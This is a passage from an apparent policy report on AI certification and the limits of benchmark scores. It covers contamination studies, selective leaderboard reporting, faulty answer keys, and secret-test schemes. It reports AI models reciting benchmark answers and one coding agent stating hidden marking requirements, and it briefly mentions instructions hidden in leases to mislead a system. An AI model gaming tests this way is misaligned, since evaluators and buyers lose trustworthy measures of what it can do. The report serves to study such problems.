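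All of these figures assume that the trials are independent. Suppose the 200 questions come from only 40 leases, with five questions on each. If the system misreads the layout of one lease, it may get all five wrong. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per lease and ρ measures how similar results on the same lease are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.5, the 200 questions provide as much information as 67 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 83% and 96%.

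Repeating the same questions does not solve the problem. If a laboratory puts 300 questions to the system ten times each, it has 3,000 trials, but if the system answers each question the same way every time, only 300 of them provide new information. The limit on the failure rate is then closer to 1 in 100 than to 1 in 1,000. How consistently a system answers varies by task. NIST tested models on two sets of puzzles, one about tables and one about logic. The models averaged about 83% on both, but they answered individual questions about tables more consistently.

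Consistency is worth reporting separately from accuracy. Of two lease readers that each get 8% of questions wrong, one might fail on the same questions every time, so staff could learn which clauses to check by hand, while the other might fail unpredictably. Princeton University researchers ran 14 frontier models through more than 500 benchmark runs, applied twelve measures of reliability, and concluded that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient. They call their findings preliminary.

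NIST also distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a system's performance on the particular questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider interval because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. Some pairs of models differ significantly on the fixed test but not on the wider population. A developer may want to know which model scored higher on the fixed questions, but the property firm will ask about its own leases, so its certificate has to give generalized accuracy.

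Even generalized accuracy assumes that future questions resemble the test questions. If the firm starts uploading scanned leases, or buys a chain of shops with a different type of contract, the interval no longer applies to its work. Adding test questions of the old kind would not fix this. The firm would have to check a sample of answers on the new leases, and the certificate could list which changes in use require this check.

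### Expiry, updates and withdrawal

IT security offers the closest precedent for an expiry date. Certificates issued under Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, once had no time limit, so buyers could not judge whether an old one still meant anything. In 2019 the participating countries adopted a limit, five years by default. CCDB's *Certificate validity* (2021) states that a certificate is technically valid only at the time of issue, because nobody can predict new methods of attack, and that the five-year period is an administrative compromise.

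A Common Criteria certificate for version 1.0 of a product does not automatically cover version 1.0.1, as CC Users Forum's *What happens when a certified product changes?* points out. To avoid testing everything again, CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021) asks the developer to analyse the effect of each change. If the certifying authority agrees that the effect is minor, it adds the new version to the existing certificate. A major change requires new work by independent evaluators and a new certificate.

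This procedure would be harder to apply to language models. A programmer can often trace which functions a patch affects, but nobody can reliably predict which answers about leases will change after extra training. The developer's analysis would therefore have to rest largely on rerunning the tests. A sensible default might be to suspend the certificate until the system passes a re-test if the model version, provider or standing instructions change, but not if only the colour of the buttons changes.

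Common Criteria also has a re-assessment procedure for unchanged products, in which evaluators repeat their search for weaknesses using the attack methods that have appeared since the first certificate. "Cannot" claims about AI need the same treatment, because an unchanged model may be able to do more a year later, when people have found better prompts and built better tools. A "can" claim about a frozen system lasts longer, because new methods do not remove an ability the system has already shown. It weakens mainly when the users or their documents change.

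Under ISO/IEC 17065, the certification body must tell anyone who asks whether a certificate is valid, and must periodically check products that carry its mark. If it withdraws a certificate, it must correct the public record so that nothing suggests the product is still certified. For a hosted AI system, a periodic check could be a small set of new questions sent through an ordinary customer account, which would also reveal whether the model had changed without notice.

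### What the laboratory did not test

A certified AI system may fail in ways that nobody tested, like the coffee pot whose certificate covered only its cord. In a draft of the IT security standard behind Common Criteria, ISO/IEC advise buyers to check whether the properties and methods in an evaluation fit their own situation. A buyer can do that only if the certificate lists what the evaluation left out. No list could be complete, so the certifier has to guess what readers would otherwise assume was covered. For the lease-reading system, the list might include scanned pages, other languages, retail leases, advice on whether to sign, and resistance to instructions hidden in a lease to mislead the system.

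Few people will read a certificate's full list of limits. The British focus groups on AI assurance showed little interest in how a certifier reaches its decision. The certificate's title should therefore state the most important limits, for example "certified for typed English office leases" instead of "certified AI".

Disclosure does not fix a bad test either. *Evaluation Cards* found that published advice covers how evaluators run tests much less often than what they disclose. A certificate can list every setting and exclusion accurately and still rest on questions that have little to do with leases. Someone has to judge the test itself, which is one reason ISO/IEC 17065 assigns the review of the evidence to a person who took no part in the evaluation.

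### Can anyone certify a general-purpose system?

The model inside the lease reader can probably also write software, translate contracts and explain fractions to a child. A critic could argue that such a system is impossible to certify because no laboratory can sample all its uses. Stanford HAI's guide supports part of this argument. Developers rarely test general-purpose models with a particular task in mind. They try to measure broad skills such as reasoning, for which valid tests are much harder to design.

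The same guide considers a test of one specific task much easier, so a certifier can certify the lease reader only for reading leases. Some evidence suggests that outside assessment works for single applications. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) tried their own assessment method on a tool that tags business documents in a large company and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing. The method revealed problems specific to each system, and six experts gave broadly favourable opinions. However, it examines how an organisation builds and runs a system as well as the results, and it does not produce a certificate of ability. In August 2026 NIST (2026) announced TEVV-Athlon, a framework for organising tests that assessors can adapt to each application, but it sets no pass marks.

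The reply works for products like the lease reader, but if every use needs about 1,700 questions, and a new set after each major update, certifiers will cover only uses with many buyers or high stakes. A firm with an unusual task will still have to run its own trial. Employees also use products for tasks outside the certified use, such as asking the lease reader to draft a letter to a tenant, and may assume that the certificate still applies.

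The simple form of the reply fails for claims that a model cannot do something. A vendor can tell customers to use a model only for leases, but somebody who wants help with an attack will ignore the instruction. The certifier can still narrow the claim to one kind of harm, such as breaking into bank software, but the testers then have to try any route to that harm that a determined attacker might take, including routes the vendor never intended.

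## Experiments on public benchmarks: why a score is not a certificate

Researchers have checked public benchmark scores by writing new versions of old tests, looking for signs that models had memorized the questions, submitting the same model twice, and reviewing answer keys by hand.

### Has the model seen the questions before?

One way to check whether a model has memorized a test is to write a second, equally hard test and see whether the score drops. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this for GSM8K, a public set of word problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Human writers drafted 2,108 new problems without help from language models, and 1,205 remained after several rounds of checks. The researchers kept this new test, GSM1k, unpublished.

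The comparison works only if the two tests are equally difficult. When people saw four old problems and one new one, they identified the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Other people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new test was slightly easier, if anything.

Even so, some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems. The best models of the time lost little or nothing, perhaps because they could solve such problems whether or not they had seen the originals. Zhang and colleagues preferred this explanation to the idea that leading developers had cleaned their data more carefully. Mistral Large was the only model in its family without a drop, and its developer was unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model. Phi-2, which lost 6%, still solved more than half of the new problems, so it could do some arithmetic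 even though its original score was inflated.

These results are dated, since GSM8K is no longer difficult for leading models. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes another comparison, from 2024. Researchers used four statistical checks to match new questions to a public question-answering test. Among 20 models, the largest gap between scores on the two sets was 16 percentage points.

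The newest evidence, from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), is worse for some models. Researchers tested four base models, which are language models not yet trained to act as assistants. They gave each model a benchmark question and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some went on to write out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, including a misspelling of "example" in one of them.

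The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every question it had reproduced as wrong.

| Base model | Original average | Average with reproduced questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE drops from first to last, but its new average is not a good estimate of its ability. It could probably have solved many of the reproduced problems anyway, and the method cuts its HumanEval score from 100% to an implausible 3.66%. However, the researchers counted only complete, nearly word-for-word matches, so they may have missed questions that a model had learned but did not recite. ERNIE's original five-point lead is therefore poor evidence that it was the best of the four.

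The evidence is less direct for finished products, which people mostly use instead of base models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports tests of two coding agents on 89 programming tasks and on altered versions with different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The changes could also have made the tasks harder, so these drops are weaker evidence than the GSM1k comparison, which used problems of matched difficulty.

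Kimi's behaviour on another test is harder to explain innocently. One task asked it to harmonize a tune in the style of a Bach chorale. When the researchers had it list its instructions, it included the exact ranges of all four voices, which appeared only in the hidden tests used for marking. An automatic judge found that Kimi stated hidden requirements during normal work in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

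None of these studies could control what went into the training data. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained its own small models on web text with copies of a mathematics test mixed in. Models trained with a single copy beat the result estimated for a model with unlimited computing power and clean data. Further training on new text weakened the effect. The largest model had only 344 million parameters, so the effect may be quite different in frontier models.

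### The best of 27

On Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by LMArena, visitors type a request, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses. Because there are no fixed questions, a developer can't simply memorize the answers, but it may be able to choose which of its results the public sees.

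Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, gathered data on about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some developers had tested many versions of a model privately and published a score for only one. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 in the first three months of 2025. The researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

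Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose 27 versions have the same true level, and each measured score differs from it by a random, normally distributed error. The chance that one version scores less than two standard errors above its true level is 97.72%. The chance that all 27 do is 0.9772²⁷, or about 54%, so 46% of the time at least one version exceeds that mark. The expected value of the highest score, measured in standard errors above the true level, is

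∫ x · 27 φ(x) Φ(x)²⁶ dx ≈ 2.0,

where φ is the density of the standard normal curve and Φ(x) is the share of the curve below x. The developer can therefore expect to gain about two standard errors from luck alone.

On Chatbot Arena, the gain from publishing the best of several versions is modest if each version gets enough votes. For a model that wins half its comparisons against opponents of known strength, the standard error of the score is roughly 347/√n points after n votes. With 3,000 votes it is about 6 points, so the best of 27 versions would gain around 13 points. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* similarly estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It adds that the gain disappears as new visitors vote on the published model.

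Singh and colleagues found much larger gains in their simulation but reported them inconsistently, giving about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. In its technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena objects that the result depended entirely on how much variation the researchers assumed. LMArena also argues that choosing a version that really is better is not bias, because a benchmark should help people find the best model. LMArena has the better argument about the size of the gain from pure luck.

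The researchers also tried this on the real leaderboard. They submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice without telling LMArena that the entries were identical. The entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. But a developer who may submit many versions and publish one can benefit from that noise by publishing the version with the highest score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

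Llama 4 shows why real differences between versions matter too. When Meta launched the model in April 2025, its announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, gave a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick, which ranked second on the leaderboard. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the standard version later ranked 32nd, but cautions that only marginal differences separated many models on the list.

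LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons. The model's answers were longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons, and it dropped to fifth place when LMArena adjusted for style. The experimental version was probably better at winning votes, so new votes would not have removed its whole lead, but it wasn't the model people could download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customized the model to suit human preferences.

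Meta's head of generative AI denied that the company had trained on test sets. Yann LeCun, its departing chief AI scientist, later said the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports. LeCun also said he had had almost no involvement with the language models since the first Llama, so his account of the testing was not first-hand.

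LMArena has since announced that if a developer tests more than 10 versions in parallel, the published score will be provisional until 2,000 new votes come in. The new votes help correct for a lucky score, but developers may still keep the other scores private. Willison criticized LMArena's first reply to the study for not addressing these unpublished scores, which would help people judge how well a developer usually does.

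### One model, several correct scores

Developers also choose the conditions of a test. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, an interactive reasoning test, using the standard harness (the software that connects a model to its tasks and tools). With a custom adapter, its score was nearly perfect according to Buntz's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%* (2026), and 99.9% according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Both scores can be correct. The standard harness allows a fair comparison with other models, while the custom one better shows what the model can do with suitable software. A customer needs to know which setup is closer to the product on sale.

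Small choices in marking can also change a score. The testing firm Artificial Analysis at first failed to recognize some multiple-choice answers from Llama 4 Scout that began with "The best answer is". After the firm changed its marking, with no change to the models, Scout's score on its combined index rose from 36 to 43, while the score of the larger Llama 4 Maverick rose by one point.

Allowing more attempts can also raise a score. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 very hard mathematics problems (13%) in one run. The model also solved six in a second run, but not all the same ones, so it solved eight (17%) at least once. Averaging several runs makes the result steadier without inflating it in this way, so a reader needs to know whether "ten attempts" means an average of ten or the best of ten.

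Developers do not always use the whole test either. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real software projects. Starting with its o3-mini model, OpenAI reported results on 477 of them. Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for Claude 4. Suppose a model solves 382 of the 477 tasks, or 80%. Its score on the full set could be anywhere from 76.4%, if it failed all 23 missing tasks, to 81%, if it solved them all. The scores of leading models often differ by less than these 4.6 percentage points.

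Internet access raises a different problem. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified are bugs that programmers fixed long ago, so an agent with a web browser may be able to look up the fix. Cursor, a company that makes AI coding software, warns that a score can then reflect answer retrieval as well as programming ability. It does not recommend banning web access everywhere, because programmers use the web at work. The tester has to decide which ability to measure, then report the setup.

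Developers also choose which benchmark results to publish. An appendix to *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* lists 11 commercial model releases from April 2025 to March 2026 and which of the study's 56 benchmarks each one used. At least eight included results for MMLU or its successor MMLU-Pro. For Grok 4.1, xAI instead reported one test of sycophancy and one of hazardous knowledge. A reader comparing Grok 4.1 with the other releases would find no shared result from these 56 benchmarks.

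Researchers can remove much of this variation by running the models themselves. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks with the same harness, prompts and computing budgets. This makes the comparison fair, but it does not show which budget is closest to ordinary use.

### Wrong answer keys

The tests themselves contain mistakes. SWE-bench Verified was supposed to be the corrected version of an older benchmark. OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, and kept 500. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in about 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

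Most of the faulty tasks had tests that rejected correct work. In one case, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. If all 82 tasks were impossible to pass without such hidden information, a perfect programmer would score about 84% on the benchmark. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which would have left little room to measure further progress.

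Faulty tasks also reward memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. One needed an "edit_only" setting that the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning included roughly which release of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Because GPT-5 had access to the answers, OpenAI used another model to check that it had not revealed too much.

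The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that OpenAI may have had a strategic reason for dropping the test, since contamination can make rivals look better. However, anyone can check the published examples. OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

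In the second audit, researchers working with AI agents judged 200 tasks to be broken, and a separate group of engineers counted 249. A score of 80.3% is hard to reconcile with either number unless models pass some of the broken tasks. One explanation is that some tests check too little, so incomplete work passes. The engineers named this as the most common problem for 9.4% of tasks. Errors in a test can therefore raise scores as well as lower them, so adding a fixed number of points can't correct for them.

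Even simple benchmark questions are hard to write correctly. A second person solved each of the 2,108 draft problems for GSM1k, and about a third were discarded because the second answer differed from the writer's. Some of these second answers may have been the wrong ones, but discarding doubtful problems was safer than publishing them.

### From 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months

A well-made test can still become too easy to be useful. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI and funded by OpenAI, contains research-level mathematics problems. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had previously solved. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reported that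 Epoch then declared the tier saturated.

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score so high that it can no longer separate them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a systematic study of saturation, measures it from the scores of the top five models. Scores on a saturated benchmark can still be accurate. AI systems have settled several famous open problems in the past year, so the jump on FrontierMath mostly reflects real mathematical ability. Scores jumped even though Epoch does not publish the problems, so secrecy alone does not keep a test difficult.

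Researchers can replace a saturated test with a harder one, but the replacement may not stay useful for long either. Artificial Analysis has already replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE, a set of 113 expert-checked tasks drawn from private code, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*. But the 89 tasks on which DeepSeek and Kimi lost 13 to 16 points after small alterations came from DeepSWE.

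In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom present Epoch's new mathematics test, which consists of 68 problems that were unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step of a proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, and four other systems scored zero. The test has no human answer key that could be wrong, and at the start there were no published solutions to memorize. But once someone publishes a proof, that problem loses much of its value as a test.

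Adamczewski and Bloom argue that controlled tests have advantages over announcements of individual successes. Everyone can see how many problems the model tried, what each attempt cost and how much human help it received, and all models face the same problems. They do not think controlled tests eliminate contamination, since parts of a solution may already be in the mathematical literature.

### What outsiders could see

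Outsiders found many of these faults because developers and testers had let them inspect data or models. Zhang and colleagues could write a closely matched version of GSM8K because they could read the original. Singh and colleagues relied largely on comparison records that LMArena had made public, and LMArena could use its own data to dispute their estimates. People noticed the problem with Llama 4 because they could run the ordinary version themselves. The leak in ERNIE was found because Baidu had released the base model.

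Inspecting benchmarks has also become less work. OpenAI now uses AI agents to look for faulty tasks, and *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) applies automated checks to benchmarks cited in at least two of five recent model release reports. Such audits are easiest when the tasks and reference answers are public.

A certifier that keeps its tasks secret to prevent contamination would lose most of this free help. SWE-bench Verified still contained dozens of serious faults after three experts had reviewed each task, and there is little reason to think that a certifier's staff would do much better on their first try. A developer whose system failed would have a motive to look for errors but could not see the questions, and one whose system passed because of an error would have no motive to look.

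Publishing a benchmark exposes it to contamination, and public scrutiny corrects errors slowly. Researchers had used SWE-bench Verified for a year and a half before OpenAI published its audit, and by then the scores had appeared in many product announcements. An insurer using those scores to set a premium could not have waited that long for a correction.

Certification would deal best with selective reporting and unstated settings, because a certifier can make rules about both. A certificate has to name the version it covers, so Meta could not have used one for the experimental Maverick to promote the standard model. It also has to state the harness, the number of attempts and the tasks used, which would have shown that the 62.7% and 99.9% scores on ARC-AGI-3 were obtained under different conditions.

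These rules also have to cover failed attempts. Suppose a developer has 27 versions of the lease reader, each with a true success rate of exactly 90%, and submits each to its own test of 200 questions. Under the strict rule that requires 189 correct answers, each version has a 1.7% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is about 37%. The certifier would have to limit the number of submissions, raise the pass mark for repeated ones, or print the number of failures on the certificate. It would also have to find out about attempts at other certifiers.

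Certification would not by itself fix poor construct validity or wrong answer keys. In 2025, a careful, independent laboratory could have run SWE-bench Verified under perfect conditions and still have certified a score that partly reflected the model's memory of old software fixes. Certification might even make things worse, because readers would have more reason to trust the score.

A test's short life would affect certificates of ability and inability differently. A certificate that a model can solve Tier 4 problems would stay true for that version after every competitor had caught up, although it would no longer help a buyer choose between them. A regulator could learn almost nothing about the next model from a certificate that the current one cannot solve them, and would need a new test each time. Writing new questions takes a lot of work. GSM1k kept 57% of its draft questions, and at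 that rate a certifier would need about 2,900 drafts to produce a new set of 1,670 lease questions.

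## Private tasks and checked results: arrangements between a benchmark and a certificate

Developers can train on published questions, while mistakes in hidden questions may go unnoticed because few people read them. As a compromise, several organisations open part of a test to outsiders but control who runs it or who may advertise the result.

The table compares four such arrangements. MLPerf measures how fast computers train and run AI models, and AILuminate tests how chatbots respond to hazardous requests. ARC Prize Verified scores models on abstract puzzles. SEAL is a group of rankings from Scale AI, a company that also supplies training data to AI developers.

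| | What is secret | Who runs the test | Who may see the secret part | What the public gets | How a result can be challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLPerf | Code and results, until publication | The company that submits the result | The review committee and rival submitters | Results, code and system descriptions | Rivals object before publication, MLCommons members afterwards |
| AILuminate (official test) | 12,000 prompts per language and the marking software | MLCommons | MLCommons; developers get no advance access | The assessment standard, sample prompts and grades | Comments on the method, through a working group |
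| ARC Prize Verified | The "semi-private" tasks | ARC Prize Foundation | The foundation; the tasks also pass through the model provider's computers | Test code, settings, costs and scores | The foundation investigates suspected cheating and can remove a result |
| SEAL | The test sets | Scale AI | Scale AI and its experts | A description of the method, and rankings | Outsiders can criticise the method but cannot repeat the test |

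### Rivals who read each other's code

MLCommons (2026), the industry association behind MLPerf and AILuminate, has more than 125 member organisations. A company taking part in MLPerf runs the benchmark on its own machines and submits its code, its logs and a description of the system. Knowing the tasks in advance matters less in a test of speed than in a test of knowledge, but a company could still cheat, for instance by replaying stored answers.

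Under a 2024 version of MLCommons' review rules, competitors do most of the checking. Each submitter must review at least one other submission and has a week to file objections, which must cite the lines of code at fault and the rule they break. A committee that includes every submitter spends the next week deciding on the objections. If it can't agree, each submitting organisation gets one vote, even on its own case. MLCommons accepts this conflict of interest because each organisation's rivals also vote.

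Rivals know enough to find a fault and have a commercial reason to report it. They could also overlook each other's faults, which outsiders would struggle to detect because the committee's deliberations and votes are confidential. Submitters can withdraw results in the third week, after seeing everyone else's, so the published table may leave out disappointing results, much as Chatbot Arena's did.

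Some submissions also go through an audit. Jiang's *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* describes an auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement, connects to the machine remotely, and checks that its hardware and software match the submission. The auditor reruns any tests they like and normally accepts a speed difference of up to 2%. To detect stored answers, they can ask the company to remove a layer from the model, which should make its answers bad but leave its speed about the same. If the answers are still good, the software probably isn't computing them.

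After publication, any MLCommons member can object to a result. At least four working-group chairs screen the objection, and if they don't reject it, they appoint an investigator with no conflict of interest.

MLCommons designed a newer version, MLPerf Endpoints, to accept submissions at any time instead of twice a year, while keeping peer review and audits. MLCommons' submission checker software makes the first checks, such as whether the model is accurate enough and whether completed and failed requests add up to the number sent. The benchmark can now test a system through just a web address, which makes cloud services easy to include. But the address doesn't show which model or machine is behind it, so the submitter's description of the system still needs checking.

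NVIDIA (2026) announced in November that its machines led the first full round of MLPerf Endpoints. Zhihan Jiang, who co-wrote the announcement, also wrote the audit guidelines. This illustrates how closely the competitors are involved in running the process, though it doesn't suggest that anything was wrong with the results.

Anyone can run MLPerf privately, but MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require a company that quotes a result without submitting it for review to disclose that the result is unverified. A certifier of AI ability could copy this rule. It could also let rival developers inspect its test software, but not the questions, because they might train on them.

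### Twelve thousand prompts to practise on

AILuminate tests behaviour more than ability, so a good grade is closer to a safety certificate than a capability certificate, but its method of keeping prompts secret would suit either kind. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* explains that suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as the test needed, and MLCommons split them into a practice test and a hidden official test. Each half has about 12,000 prompts per language, according to MLCommons' *Technical Users*. At launch, MLCommons openly released a tenth of the practice prompts and offered the rest on request.

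Outsiders can inspect the practice half, and if they find badly written prompts there, the official half probably contains similar ones. Comparing the two scores can also show whether a developer has trained on the practice prompts. Suppose a chatbot responds safely about 90% of the time. If the halves are equally hard and the prompts independent, the two scores should differ by less than about 0.8 percentage points 95% of the time, so chance would be unlikely to explain a practice score five points higher than the official one.

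The marking software is a group of AI models that judge whether each response violates the standard. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) reports that developers get no advance access to this software or to the official prompts. However, MLCommons offers an online practice test that uses the same software. A developer may still learn from the practice results which answers the software tends to accept, and could train a chatbot to give similar ones. Limiting the number of practice runs would reduce this risk.

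In February 2026 MLCommons announced the AILuminate Global Assurance Program, which builds on the benchmark and is backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. The programme is meant to fill a gap in ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for a company's procedures but does not specify measurements that would show whether a model's risks are acceptable. The plans include a testing service that developers can build into their work before a release, a risk label for people without technical knowledge, and a framework for adapting the tests to other languages and industries.

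The testing service would offer both practice runs and official tests. The label would be the part most like a certificate. To serve as one, it would also have to state the exact model version and test conditions, and someone would have to withdraw it when the model changed.

### Puzzles that are only partly secret

The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, runs the models itself. Under the policy in its *ARC Prize Verified*, anyone can download the public tasks, but only a few trusted parties have access to a private set used in a prize competition. The foundation tests commercial models on a third set, called semi-private because it has to send these tasks to the model provider's computers, where some could leak.

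The foundation requires providers to agree not to retain the tasks, and it releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year. It also monitors the gap between public and semi-private scores, since a narrowing gap may mean the semi-private tasks have leaked. This check becomes less useful as models improve, because two scores near 100% are bound to be close. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

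Secrecy can also prevent testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the foundation declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic required data retention. Buyers had no verified score for that model until the two sides could agree on terms.

The foundation publishes its test software, each model's settings and the cost of the run. It labels whether each result came from the standard harness or a provider's own adapter, so readers can see why GPT-6 Astra has two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3. It promises to publish results within 30 days of a model's release, or of the end of testing if the model is already public, and sponsors cannot delay publication. A developer therefore has less opportunity to hide a bad result than on a leaderboard where it chooses what to publish.

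The scores are less precise than they look. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the semi-private set for ARC-AGI-2 has 120 tasks, and the foundation runs each test only once. If every task counts as either right or wrong, Opus 5's score of 90.4% has a 95% interval of roughly 84% to 94%. Opus 5 would therefore fail under a strict guard-band rule even if the pass mark were 85%.

Chance also affects the foundation's check on open-source entries. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation accepts a new score only if the public and semi-private results are within three percentage points of each other. A system with a true success rate of 90% on both sets would fail this check more than a quarter of the time, even if its public score were exactly 90%.

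Developers can display a badge next to a verified score, and the policy discusses these badges under the heading "certified scores". But the foundation sets no level that a model must reach, so the badge is closer to a signed test report than to a certificate. It confirms who ran the test and how, and readers must decide whether 30% or 90% is good enough for a given purpose.

If the foundation suspects cheating, it can investigate, remove the result and bar the developer from future tests. A panel of three academics reviews the policy but not individual results. Outsiders can rerun the public tasks, but they need another test to challenge a semi-private score.

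Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games. The Decoder reports that the model's gain over its predecessor was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and that it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thought the results were consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on similar games. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that they did not rule out a broader improvement in reasoning. Readers cannot settle the disagreement by inspecting the tasks, because both sets are private.

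### One company writes, runs and marks the test

Scale AI discloses less about the tests behind its SEAL rankings. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues report that experts write and review Scale's unpublished test sets, and that Scale excludes models that may already have been exposed to the prompts. Scale explains its general method, but researchers cannot repeat the tests or study individual errors. Truong and colleagues also worry that the training data Scale sells may resemble its test questions, which could give customers an advantage even if nobody leaks a question.

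A right of reply would help a little. Signal65, a commercial testing firm, gives vendors five business days to point out factual errors before it publishes a result. Vendors cannot veto publication or dictate which products it compares with theirs, which protects the firm's independence. But a developer can hardly point out errors in an answer key it isn't allowed to see. An outside expert who reads the questions under a confidentiality agreement could point out such errors.

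### Which part should stay secret?

Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private and publishing its design. The content includes the questions, the answer key, the marking rule and the formula that turns marks into a score. The design covers the ability the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so.

They take the SAT, the American college admissions test, as their example. The College Board keeps current questions secret but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. They argue that AI tests need stricter secrecy because students remember only some of the questions, while a provider whose model takes a test over the internet receives every question in full and could store it.

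They also draw on economic theory. In a model by Ederer and colleagues, a principal rewards an agent for several kinds of performance but hides how much each one counts. The agent then has to spread its effort instead of concentrating on whatever is rewarded most. Hiding the weights can work better than any open rule if the agent dislikes risk and knows its own strengths better than the principal does. A developer facing a test with hidden weights might similarly work on all the abilities the test covers. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that such results depend on the assumptions, and that openness can be better when developers respond to a known test by making real improvements.

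Before a certifier could use their proposal, it would need one change, which is to publish the scoring thresholds rather than hide them along with the questions. Buyers of the lease reader need to know that it had to answer 90% of the questions correctly, and publishing that pass mark gives away none of the answers. If a certificate combines several abilities, the weights should be published too, since a buyer who cares about rent clauses needs to know how much those clauses counted toward the result.

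In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, published by Tech Policy Press, Jake Taylor (2026) calls for public safety benchmarks that people can interpret. Taylor, who helped establish the US government's AI safety work at NIST, wants a public tier of tests alongside the classified ones, and wants federal agencies to require evidence from the public tests when they buy AI systems. That evidence would state what the tester checked, by which method, and how uncertain the result is. Taylor now runs a company that develops AI with trustworthy outputs, which could benefit from such purchasing rules.

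Taylor's best example is mathematics. When an AI system produces a proof in a form that software can check, anyone can download the proof and verify it within minutes. The test needs no secret answer key, and the checker rejects a wrong proof even if its author knows how the checker works. FrontierMath Erdős works this way.

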